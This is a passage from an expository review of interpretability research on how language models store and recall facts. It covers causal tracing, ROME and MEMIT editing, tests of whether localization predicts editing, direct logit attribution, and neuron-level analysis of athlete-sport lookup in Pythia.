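Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to capture interactions between heads without testing every subset. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together and learns which heads to sample more often, starting with large sets and shrinking them during training. On GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this schedule beat using single heads for the whole of training on every measure they used. Removing the resulting circuits hurt task performance at least as much as removing circuits chosen by exact single-head scores, a modest gain over the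 hardest baseline. The method still outputs a ranking of heads, so researchers still have to choose a cutoff.

No per-component score, including Shapley values, avoids that decision. If the same loss of 0.16 is spread equally over 4,000 edges instead of forty, each edge gets a value of 0.00004, far below the threshold of 0.002, so all of them are removed. A rule based on the running total, which keeps edges until they hold 90% of the total value, would retain 3,600 of them, and removing the other 400 would cause a loss of only 0.0016. The resulting circuit would be very large, which is correct here because all 4,000 edges contribute equally.

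## Tracing and editing facts one layer at a time and several at a time

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They restored some of the activations in a corrupted run to see which ones brought back the correct answer, then rewrote the weights of one layer to see whether the model's answer changed. Both experiments pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. But restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the tracing result applies to groups of ten layers, not single layers.

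### Noise on the subject

Causal tracing is activation patching in the denoising direction, with random noise in place of a second prompt. The experimenter takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupts it by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The experimenter then restores one activation at one token position to its value from the clean run.

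Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ for its probability after restoring activation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

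They began by restoring the whole residual stream at one position after one layer. Restoring it at the last token of the prompt in the final layers worked well, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there. They also discovered a second site at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, nearly half of the total effect.

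The residual stream is a running sum, so its value after layer 15 includes everything that every layer up to and including 15 has added at that position. The peak at layer 15 therefore shows how much useful information has arrived by that layer, but not which layers supplied it.

### Ten layers at a time

To find which layers supply the decisive information, Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time. The effects were "generally negligible", and they concluded that the information accumulates across layers. They then restored ten consecutive layers together, from four below a chosen layer to five above it, and plotted the result at the chosen layer. The average indirect effect of MLP layers at the last subject token peaked at 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17. Attention layers at the same position reached only 1.6 points.

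The best window varied from fact to fact. Choosing the best window and position separately for each prompt raised the right answer's probability to 23.6% on average, which recovers about 82% of the probability lost to the noise. The best single choice for all prompts raised it to 15.0%, which recovers about 35%. Some of that gap is luck, because the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, but some of it reflects real differences between prompts. For example, when the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, restoring activations mattered at "Mitsubishi" but not at "Electric".

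Meng and colleagues got better evidence that MLP layers matter from a further test, in which they restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. So the early states help because later MLP layers process them. Holding attention outputs fixed didn't produce this pattern. Because this test also disables many MLP layers at once, it can't show whether any single layer is critical.

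Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall is more distributed than its reputation might suggest. They proposed that each middle MLP layer uses the subject to retrieve stored properties and adds them to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

### What a window can and cannot localise

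If only the MLP in layer 20 matters, every ten-layer window that includes layer 20 has the full effect, so the plot shows a plateau from layer 15 to layer 24. If layers 15 to 24 each contribute a tenth of the effect, the plot instead shows a triangle that peaks at layer 19, where the window covers all ten.

The two shapes are easy to tell apart for one fact, but may not be in an average over many facts. If each fact depends on a single layer, and those layers are spread evenly from 15 to 24, the plateaus average to exactly the same triangle. The average effect of restoring one layer is also the same in both cases, a tenth of the total. Only single-layer tests on individual facts can distinguish a model that spreads every fact over ten layers from one that keeps each fact in one of ten layers. Single restorations were "generally negligible", which favours spreading each fact over ten layers,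 though Meng and colleagues give no fact-by-fact figures for them.

A window also can't divide its effect among its members. Let $W(l)$ be the effect of the window centred on layer $l$ and $s(l)$ the effect of restoring layer $l$ alone. If effects add up, moving the window one layer along gives

$$W(l+1) - W(l) = s(l+6) - s(l-4)$$

and the window plot contains nothing that the single-layer effects don't. If effects do not add up, the surplus belongs to the group, and no calculation on the plot can assign it to particular layers.

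Zhang and Nanda measured that surplus in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP layers at the last subject token in windows, then restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. With the same kind of noise and the same probability measure that Meng and colleagues had used, the peak for windows was higher by these factors:

| Window size | Window peak ÷ peak of summed single effects |
|---|---|
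| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the single-layer effects. One is that when only one layer is restored, neighbouring layers still pass on corrupted information, which a joint restoration blocks. The other is that the layers in a window may together perform a step that none of them can perform alone.

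Measuring effects in probability could also produce some of the surplus. If the right one of two answers has a probability of 8.5% and each of five layers adds 0.2 to its logit, restoring one layer adds 1.7 percentage points, so five separate restorations add up to 8.5 points. Restoring all five together adds 11.7 points, which is 1.38 times as much, even though the layers don't interact. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a surplus of at least 20% across their measures, which included the logit difference.

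If the layers' effects simply added, the ratio would be exactly 1. If the layers formed an AND gate, restoring one at a time would have no effect and the ratio would be enormous. If they were interchangeable, each would restore the full effect alone and the ratio would be below 1. At a ratio of 1.59, the ten single-layer effects add up to 63% of the window's peak, so these layers behave mostly like a sum. If that ratio holds for the 6.6-point peak that Meng and colleagues found, each layer restored alone would contribute about 0.4 points, out of a total effect of 18.6.

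How localised recall looks also depends on how the input is corrupted. With Gaussian noise, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, the peak was a fifth to half as high and barely stood out. The choice of measure also changed which token position appeared more important. Under noise, the total effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times that at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference. They recommend restoring single layers first and using windows of several layers only if the single-layer effects are small.

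Restoring a single layer also had little effect in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They found little effect from one layer, so they restored several layers at a time. In all four models, the effect peaked in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The peaks were lower and wider in the diffusion models, even among facts that the models predicted with similar confidence. Park and Jo infer that recall is more distributed in diffusion models, but the average peak would also be wide if the location varied more from fact to fact.

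### Measuring concentration with a Gini coefficient

Judging from a plot whether an effect is concentrated is subjective. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, instead used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If $x_i$ is the normalised average indirect effect at layer $i$ and the model has $L$ layers,

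$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L\sum_i x_i}$$

The measure of how concentrated the effects are across a model's $L$ layers is 0 if all layers have equal effects and $(L-1)/L$ if one layer has the whole effect. It was calculated for 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model completed correctly.

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size built on Qwen, the effects of attention were highly concentrated in layer 4. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the effects of both attention and MLP layers were spread more evenly across layers. Most other models showed the same pattern as others in their family, but GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large were among the exceptions.

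Choe and colleagues then restored the residual stream while holding the most concentrated attention or MLP layer at its corrupted value, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

| Model | Drop with MLP held | Drop with attention held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model built on Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | about 0% |

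In the two Qwen-based models, the attention layer with the most concentrated effect was almost dispensable. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can reach later layers by other attention routes. They therefore set five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens were still related to the subject. This time, blocking early attention layers in the Qwen-based models substantially reduced that number, as expected if several attention layers can do the same job. But they changed the outcome measure as well as the number of layers, so the result isn't clean evidence of redundancy.

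The MLP column seems to contradict the negligible single-layer effects, since holding one MLP layer fixed appears to remove 70–90% of the effect. The procedure may explain this. Choe and colleagues built on the code from the earlier tracing work, in which this intervention holds every MLP layer at the position fixed. If their version does the same, the large drops are the joint effects of all those layers.

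The coefficient is unreliable for comparing models of different depths. If $k$ of a model's $L$ layers share the effect equally and the others have none, it equals $1-k/L$, so ten equal layers score 0.17 in a 12-layer model and 0.79 in a 48-layer one. Restoring windows of layers also lowers it. In a 28-layer model, an effect that comes from a single layer scores 0.96 with single-layer restoration but about 0.64 with ten-layer windows, because ten neighbouring windows all include that layer. Choe and colleagues calculated the coefficient from averages over facts, so a low value could mean that every fact is spread across many layers or that different facts depend on different layers.

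### Writing a fact into one layer

Editing seemed to offer an independent check. If a layer stores a fact, changing the right weights in that layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) for this purpose. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over texts that end with the subject. The value $v_*$ is the vector that the layer should output for that key.

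To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches by gradient descent for a $v_*$ that makes "Paris" likely, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". It then changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that every shift it produces is a multiple of the same vector.

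Meng and colleagues tested ROME in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one on essentially all of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the right answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the centre of the best tracing window. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts. However, the edits worked in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle did not change its output when prompted for Seattle's landmark.

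### Spreading the edit over several layers

In a follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) reasoned that since each MLP layer only adds to a running sum, an edit could also accumulate across layers. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each new fact over a range of layers. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 through 8.

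MEMIT first finds the vector $z$ that the residual stream should contain after the last layer of the range, $L$, for the model to give the new answer. It then works upwards through the layers. At layer $l$, it changes the weights so that the layer's output moves by

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L-l+1}$$

where $h^L$ is the current state of the stream after layer $L$. Layer 3 therefore supplies a sixth of the required change. MEMIT runs the model again, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If each step works as intended, all six layers contribute equally.

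The difference is large after many edits. ROME did well with up to 10 edits in GPT-J but began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits, its combined score for new answers, paraphrases and similar subjects was 50.3 out of 100, while MEMIT scored 85.8.

MEMIT and ROME differ in more than the number of layers they edit. MEMIT calculates all 10,000 edits to a layer together and balances them against existing memories, while ROME makes them one after another and forces each to fit exactly. With few edits, ROME even generalised slightly better to paraphrases than MEMIT did. MEMIT's results show that new facts can be spread over six layers, but they are compatible with almost any arrangement of the facts the model had already learned, so they don't show that the model itself spreads facts over several layers.

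### Where tracing fails to predict editing

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing results, each averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact to test whether editing a layer works better for facts that tracing places at that layer.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J with five-layer windows. MEMIT and ROME usually edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but the tracing effect for many facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and near zero at most other layers.

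A regression gave the same result. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Nearly all edits therefore succeeded regardless of the tracing results, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments largely address this limitation. They tried four editing methods on five problems, which included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a noisy subject. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% for other predictors to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Editing five layers at once, to match the tracing window, made no difference, and neither did restricting the comparison to facts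 with sharply concentrated traces.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same weak relationship in more models, and it chooses which layers to edit by their gradients rather than by tracing. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to select a contiguous range of layers to edit.

### Why an edit can succeed where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues' main explanation is that an edit overrides what other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose that ten MLP layers each add 0.3 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris", for a total of 3. An edit at one layer that adds 6 in favour of "Paris" reverses the answer, whether that layer previously supplied 0.3 or nothing. ROME searches for a layer output that makes the model produce "Paris", and this search does not depend on what the layer contributed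 before.

An edit at the subject's position can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries the change to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer, which is presumably why that layer was the exception in Hase and colleagues' results. If so, how well an edit works depends partly on the layer's position in the network, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

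Hase and colleagues themselves raise the difficulty that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. One possible answer is that ROME searches for a new vector at each layer, and so can find one that the remaining layers can use.

They also argue that tracing identifies which activations carry the information when the subject is noisy, while editing depends on where changing weights would alter the answer to a normal prompt. Consistent with this, tracing predicted editing success best when the editing problem used the same noisy subject. But it still explained only about 3% more of the variance, so the mismatch in inputs can't be the main reason tracing predicts editing success poorly. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, propose instead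 that an edit succeeds by changing a step that recall requires, wherever the fact itself may be.

A simpler possibility is that the traced peak is not a stable property of a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Further training can also move the peak. In *Moir*, it shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 in a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning. If many layers contribute about equally, small differences in wording or weights would be enough to change which window ranks highest. Such a peak would be a poor guide to editing even if tracing measured each layer's contribution perfectly.

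Some researchers interpret peaks in different layers as separate storage sites. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, while specific instances of the rule peaked in layers 13 to 15. Its method therefore edits the two groups of layers separately. The pattern also held in three other models, so it is probably not just noise. But Hase and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that editing can confirm where the knowledge is stored.

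The most direct test of whether a successful edit confirms a localization concerns truthfulness instead of facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, that earlier research had linked to truthful answers. The standard intervention, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, made the model far more truthful when applied to these heads than to random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets of 16 did as well as the chosen set, and both did about as well as fine-tuning every attention layer. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had looked promising in the earlier search.

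The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may not be entirely ordinary. But the original contrast with random heads arose mostly because the intervention was weak. If an edit is strong enough to succeed in many places, we can't use it to identify the place that the unedited model uses.

Coarser claims about location are better supported, because averages from tracing and editing agree on them. In the diffusion models Park and Jo studied, edits worked best at the last subject token, nearly as well at the first, and much worse after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early-to-middle ones. This range overlapped with the site found by tracing but did not match it, so Park and Jo chose the layers for their later edits by trying them out.

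## Adding up many small contributions, from heads to neurons

Causal tracing and editing treat a layer, or a block of layers, as one unit. Researchers can also divide the model's answer into contributions from each component and count how many make up the total. This gives fairly short lists of attention heads, but a determined attempt to find a simple account of the neurons that look up facts mostly failed.

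### Reading off each component's share

The logit of a token $t$ is the dot product of a fixed vector $u_t$ with the final residual stream, divided by a scaling number $s$. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs $c_i$, the logit is a sum too:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_i \frac{c_i\cdot u_t}{s}$$

Each term is one component's direct logit attribution (DLA), the amount it adds directly to the logit of $t$. One ordinary run gives every component's DLA, and the DLAs add up exactly to the logit if $s$ is fixed at its value from that run.

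Direct logit attribution (DLA) leaves out any effect a component has through later components. For example, an MLP layer may look up a fact at the subject's position, which a later head copies to the end of the prompt. The MLP layer's DLA at the end of the prompt is then zero, no matter how much the model's answer depends on that layer. DLA can also count a contribution that a later component cancels.

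Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split each head's DLA further, by the position the head attends to. This is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over those positions. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the split separates what a head adds by attending to "Michael Jordan" from what it adds by attending to "plays the sport of".

### The shape of a cumulative curve

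A list of shares doesn't show what happens when several components are missing. For that, researchers rank the components, ablate the top one, then the top two together, and so on. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the ranked components, the cumulative ablation curve is

$$A(k) = \frac{\Delta(\{v_1,\dots,v_k\})}{\Delta(\{v_1,\dots,v_n\})}$$

Suppose a hundred components produce some effect. The curve depends on how they divide the work:

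| How the components produce the effect | Curve |
|---|---|
| Five supply a fifth each, the rest nothing | climbs to 1 at $k=5$, then stays flat |
| All hundred supply a hundredth each | straight line, at 0.5 when $k=50$ |
| Any one of ten is enough | 0 until all ten are gone, then 1 |
| The model needs all of a certain ten | 1 from $k=1$ |

A steep early rise could therefore come from one component that does everything or from ten that each do an essential part. Denoising distinguishes the two, since restoring one component brings the behaviour back only in the first case.

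Ranking components by their single effects can also delay the jump, because interchangeable components have low single effects and can end up scattered down the list. Plotting $k$ on a logarithmic scale can mislead readers too, because it makes a straight line look like a sharp late rise.

### Subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs

Chughtai and colleagues applied DLA to Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts about ten relations. For each prompt they compared the right answer with other facts about the subject (for the Colosseum, "Rome") and with other answers of the right kind ("Spain"). They found four kinds of component that raise the right answer at the end of the prompt:

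- Subject heads get over ten times as much of their DLA from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. They add facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them, so a sports head still adds "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They raise many answers of the right kind, such as a long list of countries, with no preference for the correct one.
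- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP layers at the last position, taken together, also raise many answers of the right kind and don't favour the correct one.

Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower that logit.

Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive. Their definition is narrower than that of the ADDER gate in earlier sections, because the contributions must also differ in kind and overlap on the right answer. Their example is a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias favours "false" by 1.5. Only multiples of 6 come out as true, with a margin of 0.5. Removing either circuit makes the model answer "false" to every number,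 so a researcher who measured accuracy would mistake the two circuits for an AND gate, even though their contributions simply add.

To test whether the model needs each kind of component, they cut its direct route to the logits, which stops later components from compensating. The table gives the rise in loss for four of the relations:

| Relation | Normal loss | Subject heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLPs cut |
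|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| is a professor at | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

A loss of 0.68 corresponds to a typical probability of about 51% for the right answer. Cutting the MLPs lowers that to about 2%, while cutting the subject heads lowers it only to 45%. All four kinds of component contribute, but their importance varies a lot between relations. Each column reports the effect of removing a whole group of components, so the table can't show whether any single head is critical.

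The tenfold ratio that separates the categories is arbitrary, and the division may not hold in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. This stopped when Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation's tokens back to the subject, so information about the athlete had evidently moved to those tokens first.

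### One prompt worked through

Take "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in Pythia-2.8B. Head 15 in layer 22, or L22H15 for short, is a mixed head. These are its contributions to two of the candidate next words:

| | "basketball" | "games" |
|---|---|---|
| From attending to "Michael Jordan" | 0.397 | below 0.33 |
| From attending to "plays the sport of" | 1.026 | 1.082 |
| Whole head | 1.427 | 1.354 |

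The relation's tokens alone favour "games". The athlete's name favours "basketball", but by only 0.04 over "football", the next candidate. Adding the two contributions puts "basketball" ahead by 0.07. If this head alone wrote to the output, "basketball" would be only about 8% more likely than "games".

Other mixed heads do worse on their own. L17H30 adds 0.78 to "basketball" but 1.72 to "players", and over thirty words rank above "basketball" in its output. L18H25 adds 0.26 to "basketball" and 0.41 to "skating". The three heads together add about 2.5 to "basketball". The other words they boost most are mostly different for each head, so the sum raises "basketball" more than it raises the wrong words.

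The strongest relation head for this prompt ranks "games" and "roles" highest, and places soccer, tennis and football above basketball. Some subject heads do output the right sport. For Michael Jordan, L22H17 outputs "basketball" and "NBA" and little else, but it covers only one sport, so it can't do the task for Roger Federer. L17H17, a head that specialises in countries, outputs "Jordan" and "Nile" for "Michael Jordan".

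The number of components that recall seems to need depends on the measure. Relation heads and MLP layers supply 54% of the right answer's logit across the dataset, but they raise the logits for basketball and football by similar amounts. Measuring the logit difference between the two sports would cancel most of that 54% and make recall seem to need fewer components. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the original IOI study, whose circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

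### Thirty-five components out of 1,057

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, plotted a cumulative curve for a task with competing instructions. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete facts truthfully but never say a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be "Florida", which doesn't conflict with the right answer, or "California", which is the right answer. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

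They divided the last position's residual stream into 1,057 outputs: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. To score component $i$, they took the run with the harmless ban and swapped in that component's output from the run that forbade the right answer. If $r_j$ and $r_j^*$ are component $j$'s outputs in the two runs, and $\mathrm{LO}$ is the log-odds of the right answer, the score is

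$$\mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i^* + \sum_{j\ne i} r_j\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)$$

The swap doesn't affect later components, so this method measures only direct effects, as DLA does. Swapping all 1,057 outputs lowered the base-10 log-odds by 3.05, which reduces the odds by a factor of about 1,100. Swapping only the top 35 lowered the log-odds by the same amount. The larger Llama 2 models required nearly the same number of swaps, 36 for the 13B model and 34 for the 70B model, although the 70B model has about five times as many components as the 7B model.

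Reaching the total at 35 doesn't mean that 35 components do all the suppressing, because some components have the opposite effect. If sixty components each lower the log-odds by 0.1 and thirty each raise them by 0.1, the net reduction is 3. The cumulative curve reaches 3 after thirty components, rises to 6 after sixty, and falls back to 3 at the end. Someone who stopped at thirty would have picked an arbitrary half of the sixty equal contributors.

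The real curve also falls sharply at the end, which Wang and colleagues attribute to components that oppose the suppression. But the components' contributions are much less equal than in the example. The strongest head lowers the log-odds by 0.365, or 12% of the total, while the 12th-ranked component lowers them by 0.061 and the 71st by only 0.002. If the effects roughly add up, the 23 components ranked 13th to 35th supply at most 46% of the total, so the first 12 supply more than half.

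The 35 components are 3.3% of the total, but that understates their size, because seven of them are whole MLP layers, which in this model have 11,008 neurons each. Counted by parameters, the 35 make up about 15% of the network outside its embeddings. They also don't form a critical set, because no component from the thirteenth onwards supplies more than 2% of the effect, and dropping one of those would hardly matter. The 35 include only the components that write the suppression into the output, not the earlier ones that provide the information about which word to suppress.

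Even a short list of components is less useful because its members work differently. The strongest head gives 57% of its attention to the forbidden word. The twelfth-ranked component, also a head, gives that word only 0.04%, yet has about thirty times the effect of another head that gives it 8%. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain what determines where even one of these heads attends.

The heads can also suppress a word that isn't forbidden. When the forbidden word was the irrelevant "floor", Llama 2 completed the Golden Gate Bridge prompt with "California" 96.3% of the time. This fell to 17.7% when the instructions described the model as an assistant "from California", because suppressing heads attended to the state's name even though it was not forbidden. Undoing the change in the top head alone raised the figure to 37.3% and made "California" the most likely answer again. In log-odds,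 this reversed only about a fifth of the drop caused by the two added words.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

The heads in Chughtai and colleagues' study copy facts from the subject's position, so something must have put them there. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how, neuron by neuron. They took 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia-2.8B gave the right sport (baseball, basketball or American football) a probability above 50%, and stripped away as much of the model as they could:

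| Simplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, on the selected athletes | 100% |
| Replace everything from layer 16 on with a linear readout | 98% |
| Apply the readout after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Also remove the text before the name, and attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
| Also remove the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

The linear readout came from the weights of a single head, L16H20, which Chughtai and colleagues classify as a subject head for sports. So copying the answer is fairly concentrated in this task, at least when the measure compares one sport with another. Several other important heads rely partly on L16H20's output.

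For athletes with two-token names, the team also simplified the input to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. This left only five MLP layers, 2 to 6, to turn the sum into a sport. They were right 86% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The team took these layers from the original model and did not train them for this task.

The five layers contain about 51,000 neurons and no attention, which makes them an unusually clean case of factual lookup in a real language model. The lookup can't be linear. If it were, the outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would have the same sum as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", names that the model would not be expected to associate with basketball. Some neurons must therefore respond to the combination of first and last names.

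### Two explanations that failed

Google DeepMind's team tested two explanations of how the neurons do this. The simpler one, which they call single-step detokenization, has each neuron recognise combinations of names directly. A neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

with each name counted as 1 if present and 0 if not, is an AND gate. A neuron that serves two athletes also fires for "Tim Jordan", but if each athlete has many neurons and each neuron serves a different set of athletes, such errors average out. All five layers would then work in parallel, like one wide layer, and the mechanism would be a large sum of small contributions.

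Three experiments contradicted this:

- If the layers work in parallel, cutting the connections between them should do no harm. It did considerable harm, especially for connections from layer 2. The damage was clearer in loss and KL divergence than in accuracy.
- If neurons recognise the athlete, the same neurons should matter for every fact about that athlete. The team ablated each neuron in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The correlations between facts were very low, except between two facts that were both years.
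- If the neurons that feed L16H20 are themselves the AND gates, they should respond to a full name more than their response to each half predicts. The team measured this excess before and after each neuron's nonlinearity. In the median case, the neurons' own nonlinearities accounted for only about 23% of the total excess. Earlier neurons had already done most of the combining.

Cutting the connections gives weak evidence, since a later layer may just depend on a fixed adjustment from layer 2. The team concedes that the last experiment involved many subjective choices. The nine facts concern only one athlete. But the three results agree, and the strong version of the hypothesis seems clearly wrong.

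In the other explanation, "hash and lookup", early layers scramble each full name into a pattern that has almost nothing in common with the pattern for any other name, even one with the same surname. Later layers then match these patterns to sports. This lets a neuron respond to every basketball player without also responding to "Michael Duncan".

Classifiers that the team trained on the residual stream predicted the sport better after each successive layer, with a larger gain between layers 4 and 5 but no abrupt switch. Pure scrambling would instead leave no trace of the sport until the lookup stage. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to made-up ones, whereas scrambling should treat both alike.

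One prediction held up. The MLP layers went 60–70% of the way to destroying the additive structure of the names, compared with 20–40% for the same layers with shuffled weights. But MLPs are nonlinear by design, so this supports only a weak version of the hypothesis, in which early layers do some scrambling and some lookup. The team found that version extremely hard to falsify.

They did find one neuron with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 fires more for baseball players than for others, and its activation alone distinguishes them fairly well. Replacing that activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. That is a large effect for one of 51,000 neurons, but the model can clearly still recall baseball without it. The neuron also fires on unrelated text, such as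 the word "External" in "External Links".

The post describes the ambitious version of the project, reverse-engineering how the five layers work, as "mostly failed". That verdict is reasonable because the team had reduced the problem to a small, accurate piece of the model but could still say little about how its weights encode any one athlete.

Memorised facts may be especially hard to analyse this way. Researchers have found sparse neuron circuits for grammar, which has general rules that a network can use. Knowing one athlete's sport helps very little in predicting the next athlete's, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce meaningful intermediate steps. Still, a failed search is weaker evidence than a measured joint effect. With 1,500 athletes and 51,000 neurons, many different accounts would fit the data, and researchers could have missed a simple one.

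### Neurons that give access to an entity

A more recent result seems to point the other way. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons dedicated to one person, place or thing. Neuroscientists call the hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother a "grandmother cell". For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and ranked every MLP neuron by

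$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with activations measured relative to ordinary text. A neuron scores well if it fires strongly and steadily whenever the entity comes up. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

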